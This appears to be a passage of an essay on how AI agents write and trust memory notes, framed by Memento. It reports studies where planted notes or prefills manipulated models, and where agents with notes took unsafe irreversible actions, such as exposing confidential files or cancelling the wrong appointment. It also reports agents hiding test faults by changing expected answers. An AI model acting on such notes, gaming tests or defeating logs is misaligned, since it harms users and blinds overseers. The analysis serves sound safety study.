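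The researchers next altered the model's internal activity at the point where it had read the sentence, adding the pattern that normally represents bread. The model then accepted the word as its own and made up a reason, saying it had recalled a short story in which bread came after the line about the painting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that adding the pattern only after the reply did not make the apologies rarer. So the model seems to judge the word partly by checking a trace of what it was about to say, as well as by rereading it.

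Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4.1 noticed a planted concept only about 20% of the time. But the bread experiment shows that a model can sometimes check a reply against what it intended, which Leonard cannot do with Fact 6. Someone who can plant the intention as well as the word can defeat this check and make the model take responsibility for both.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found two separate kinds of self-recognition, mainly in older open models. First, a model predicts the next word more confidently when continuing its own text than when continuing another model's, even if the two sound alike. Second, when the researchers ask, a model can report that someone else wrote the start of its answer. For example, if it is asked to name any food and the researchers begin its answer with "haggis", it reports the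 insertion, apparently because it was going to give a different answer. If the researchers replace its stored trace of the question with one from a question about haggis, the model stops reporting the insertion. The reverse swap makes it disown an answer it chose freely.

A transcript gives a model more evidence for both kinds of recognition than a note does. The model can read what came before each reply and form some expectation of what it would have said. A line in a memory file lacks the conversation that led to it, so the model has little to compare it with except its own general style and opinions.

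Even with a transcript, newer models often miss text inserted into it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested which of two harmless things a model preferred, such as small independent games or blockbusters, then inserted text in which the model argued for the other. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the strongest prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

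Opus 4.5 often resisted an insertion without noticing it, returning to its usual preference while still believing that it had written the inserted text. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, it recognised the insertion but kept arguing for the wrong choice in 28% of cases. An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to detect the text, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly made them more likely to resist it. An agent that inherits a well-imitated record might therefore return to its usual preference without knowing why, or know that the record is false and follow it anyway.

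Models also rely on superficial clues. Some were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the work had succeeded, a habit that could make it harder for an agent to learn from its failures. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in by accident. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every programming transcript, including most of its own successful ones. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue an altered conversation and didn't mention tampering, the models almost never brought it up, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

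Like Leonard with notes in his own handwriting, an agent could know who wrote a record and still not know whether to trust it. In the trading test, a history that was entirely Qwen3's own kept it pursuing profit after its goal had changed.

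## Writing notes that a later reader can check

A writer can check his own note later only if it includes details he can check, such as where the information came from. If Leonard writes only "Fact 5: Drug dealer", he will later have to trust the note or ignore it, but if he adds that Teddy told him so on the telephone, he can at least ask how Teddy knew. Each such detail guards against a particular failure, and most do little about the others.

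### Evidence, scope and an ending

Evidence and reasons let the reader work out the conclusion again, which guards against honest mistakes and outdated notes. For an agent, the best evidence is often something it can repeat. Suppose an agent writes in a progress log that an export program fails on large files. If it also records the command that produced the failure, the agent in the next session can rerun the command and remove the warning if the fault is gone.

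Notes that state their scope are harder to misread. "Delete without asking, in the scratch folder, this afternoon" is hard to mistake for a general permission. An expiry date limits how long a note is relied on without being checked. An expired note should usually be checked again, not deleted, because the information may still be true, as with a patient's allergy.

A stopping condition has to name something the reader can observe. Leonard can't use "until he is dead" because he can't remember killing anyone. An agent that pays bills can write "starting payment 118" before it pays and "paid" afterwards. If a crash leaves only the first line, the agent can tell in its next session that it should check the bank account before paying again.

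None of this helps if the writer leaves out inconvenient facts. Darwin's rule of writing down contrary facts at once addresses this, because it gives the writer no time to forget them or find a reason to omit them. If the novelist who might destroy her editor's critical letters keeps 95% of them, and later finds the file empty, she should put her chance of success at about 0.78, almost as high as if she kept every one.

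The reader also needs some sign that the writer kept the rule, and may find one in the notes. If one test in five normally turns up something awkward, and the tests are independent, an honest log of twenty tests has only about a 1% chance of containing nothing awkward (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). A log with nothing awkward in it is therefore suspicious, though a writer who knew this could add a few trivial objections.

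### Signatures, logs and outside custody

A digital signature is a code that a writer computes from a text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. A signature guards against forgery and later alteration, but not against a writer who is mistaken or lying. Leonard, for example, could have signed Fact 6. The agent in *The Memory Trap* wrote every harmful note itself, so all of them would have carried valid signatures.

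An append-only log guards against deletion. One common design links the entries by giving each a code that depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ is its code, and H is a function that produces a quite different code if anything in its input changes. If someone edits or removes entry 40, the later codes no longer match. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute them, or cut off the last few entries. An outsider therefore has to hold a recent code, but doesn't need to see the notes.

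Leonard could do something similar by numbering his Polaroids and leaving the running count with a person who has no interest in his hunt. After he burned two of them, he would see from the gap in the numbers that two were missing, but he wouldn't know what they showed unless that person also kept copies. A log also protects only what someone puts in it, and Leonard never wrote down what Teddy told him. Software that automatically records every event avoids this problem, as long as the agent can't switch it off.

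Watching for deletions can also miss damage that looks like ordinary work. Liang and colleagues found that when agents with notes from ten honest test repairs went on to hide real faults, no Claude model did so by deleting a test or any of its checks. Nearly all the edits changed the expected answer or changed the input to one that didn't reveal the fault. A log would have preserved these edits, but someone would still have had to notice they were wrong.

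### Leonard's note about Dodd, rewritten

Leonard's caption for Dodd says to get rid of him and to ask Natalie. Suppose that Leonard meant to drive Dodd out of town, and that he had written this while he still remembered Natalie's accusation:

> Natalie told me tonight that Dodd beat her. I saw the bruises but not who caused them, and I haven't heard his side. Make him leave town, but do not kill him. Before doing anything, check with someone other than Natalie. The job is finished when he has driven away; then write DONE here. After Friday, check again whether this still needs doing.

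With this note, Leonard would not have to guess whether to kill Dodd. He would be less likely to go after him twice, or to turn up a month later over a quarrel that had ended. The note also records that the accusation is one person's word. If Leonard followed the original caption, he would go back to Natalie, who invented the story and would just confirm it.

The longer note would not reveal that Leonard had hit Natalie himself. If he asked Dodd, Dodd could truthfully deny hitting her, and Leonard would have one stranger's word against another's. He needed to write "I hit Natalie" at once, as Darwin's rule requires, but Natalie had hidden the pens to stop him. The rule works only if the writer has something to record with, so a recorder that was already running would have served him better.

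A dishonest writer can fill in the same form. For Fact 6, Leonard could have invented a witness, added a date and named Teddy's death as the stopping condition. Each extra detail gives the reader another chance to catch the lie, but only if he checks it.

### Proposals for agents

Lam and colleagues propose a framework called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), in which separate software controls what an agent writes to its memory. When the agent proposes a new note, the software compares it with a protected set of core facts and rejects the note if the two conflict. The design has not yet been tested in experiments.

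This should stop an agent from adding inventions that conflict with what it reliably knows, but it favours whatever was recorded first. If Leonard's tattoos were the core facts, the software would accept Fact 6, which contradicts none of them, and reject Teddy's claim that Leonard's wife survived the attack. Lam and colleagues recognise this danger and say that distinguishing drift from legitimate updates remains an open problem.

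When the agent retrieves notes, the software is supposed to withhold any that lack a signature from a trusted source, that the requester has no right to read, or that are no longer fresh. Freshness follows a formula from earlier work:

w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

where Δτ is the time since the agent last retrieved the note, η sets how quickly notes fade, and κ sets the shape of the decline. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, a note last used yesterday scores 0.97 and one last used 60 days ago scores 0.14. The formula measures use, which is a poor guide to truth. A note about an allergy that comes up twice a year could fade away, while a false tattoo that Leonard reads every morning would always count as fresh.

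SSGM also keeps an append-only log beside the editable notes and uses it to correct the notes after every N updates. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total could reach Tε over T updates, but regular correction limits it to about Nε, plus whatever error the correction itself leaves. With ε = 0.001, the limit after 500 updates is 0.5 without correction and about 0.02 with correction every 20 updates.

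The proof assumes that each correction works, which is hard to ensure if a language model makes the corrections. The measure of error is also coarse. It compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings, so losing the phrase "until I confirm" might barely change the measured error while completely changing what the agent does.

Lam and colleagues suggest testing whether drift really levels off over more than 100 turns of conversation. They expect the checks to slow the agent down. To avoid the delay, the agent could accept notes immediately and clean them up in the background, but then it may act on a bad note before cleaning it up.

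Liang and colleagues make simpler proposals, which they have not tested either. Developers could train models to record who gave a permission, for which task and on what occasion, and to treat remembered preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high. The surrounding software could store each memory with its scope, and ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference.

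### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and several of its general principles apply to notes. Anthropic wants Claude to express beliefs with exactly as much confidence as it has, and it counts "refusing to deceive yourself" as part of honesty. A Claude model that followed these principles would mark a guess as a guess in its memory file, and it would never leave itself a note it knew to be misleading, like Leonard's Fact 6 in *Memento*.

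Anthropic also suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was trying to influence someone. The test is meant for Claude's dealings with people, but it suits notes too. For example, Leonard's plan depends on his later self never learning how he chose the licence number.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents, tool results and similar material as information, not as commands it must obey. This seems to cover a memory file that Claude opens with a tool. If so, a note that reads "never ask for confirmation" is evidence of what a user once wanted, and Claude still has to judge what the user wants now.

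A user may have written some of the file as standing instructions, and Claude should give those more weight than the rest. It is less clear how much weight to give a note from an earlier session. When one instance of Claude directs others, Anthropic treats it as their operator or user, and treats the results they send back only as information. A note to a later session resembles an instruction from a directing instance, but it arrives as the contents of a file. Recording who authorised each line would let the reader weigh the user's decisions and the model's guesses differently.

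Anthropic also wants Claude to be warier of unverified text that unlocks behaviour than of text that would make it more cautious. A note reading "ask before making payments" therefore needs little checking, while one reading "payments need no approval" needs a lot. This makes sense when extra caution does little harm. It would not have helped the agents with notes instructing them to be strict critics, who went on to find flaws in sound arguments.

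### What the tests show

Anthropic's principles describe what the company wants and are not evidence of how its models behave. Some of the experiments in *The Memory Trap* bear on the remedies, although Liang and colleagues did not design them to test any. The system prompt for the confirmation tasks already told agents to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted, but notes still made most of the models act unsafely far more often. This general warning was clearly not enough, though the results can't show how much worse the agents would have been without it, because every agent received it.

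Narrower notes could also lead to unsafe action. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule in only 15% of its notes about confirmation, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. When a user asked it to prioritise speed "here", it limited the priority to that task in 22% of its notes, compared with 6% for Claude. But its notes about speed raised its rate of unsafe action in all four groups of tasks, from 7% to 29% in one group. When it had full transcripts of the same sessions instead, its rate stayed close to the level without memory.

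Recording the situation that prompted a note may help little if the note also draws a general lesson. After deleting a file for a user, Opus-4.7 recorded which file it was and added that silent safety checks were still fine. It also wrote that it should carry out instructions without seeking approval, "even for irreversible actions". When a user later asked it to remove an unreliable step from a storage process, it did so immediately in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten without it. Removing the step opened confidential case files to everyone with access to the account.

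Leaving out the rule may not be enough either. Most of GPT-5.6's notes about confirmation stated no standing rule, yet giving it these notes still made it act unsafely more often. Liang and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge any remedy by what agents do with the notes, not just by reading them. The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues' email-deletion test, where repeating the user's condition after a summary cut violations by more than half.

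### When a check is worth making

A reader can't check everything, so he needs to compare the cost of a check with the harm it might prevent. Let p be the probability that the note is wrong or doesn't apply, L the loss from acting on it in that case, and d the probability that the check would reveal the problem. Let c be the cost of checking, a the probability that the check makes him reject a note that is right, and B the loss from doing so. The check is worth making if

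p d L > c + (1 − p) a B

Suppose a note has a 1% chance of being wrong, and asking the user always gives the right answer but takes up attention worth $1. If the agent is about to delete a file worth $10, the expected loss from trusting the note is ten cents, so asking isn't worth it. If it is about to make a $1.2 million payment, the expected loss is $12,000. The note's reader rarely knows the chance that it is wrong, but when the possible loss is this large, even a tiny chance justifies asking.

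The value of d depends on where the check gets its information. In one test by Liang and colleagues, a user asked the agent to cancel a duplicate appointment and was then unavailable for questions. The two entries were on the same file and in the same week, so checking those details would have revealed nothing. Comparing the underlying records would have shown that the entries belonged to different people. In all ten runs with a note telling it to handle tasks directly, Sonnet-4.6 cancelled the appointment without comparing the records, and a person lost their last chance to enrol before a deadline. It never made this mistake in the ten runs without the note.

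It is best to check before the work begins. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation he has doubts about instead of stopping halfway through. But it also considers it a fault to ask more questions than a simple task needs. If an agent asked its user to confirm every deletion, the user would soon start approving requests without reading them, and d would fall towards zero.

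Longer notes also take up more space. If 500 notes grow from 20 tokens each to 100, loading them all takes 50,000 tokens, a quarter of a 200,000-token context, instead of 10,000. Leonard's improved note about Dodd would not fit in the margin of a Polaroid. A writer can keep a short version and say where to find the full record, but a hurried reader may never look it up. Long notes are also more likely to be summarised, and the summary may leave out the conditions that made them safer.

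A sceptical reader can lose more by rejecting true notes than he saves by catching false ones. Suppose 2% of notes are false, and a check catches 90% of those. Acting on a false note loses the reader 1,000 units, rejecting a true note loses him 100, and each check uses 1. Checking then prevents an expected loss of 18 units per note. If the reader wrongly rejects 5% of true notes, checking loses him 5.9 units per note, so it is worthwhile. If he rejects 30% of them, it loses him 30.4, and he would do better to act on the notes unchecked.
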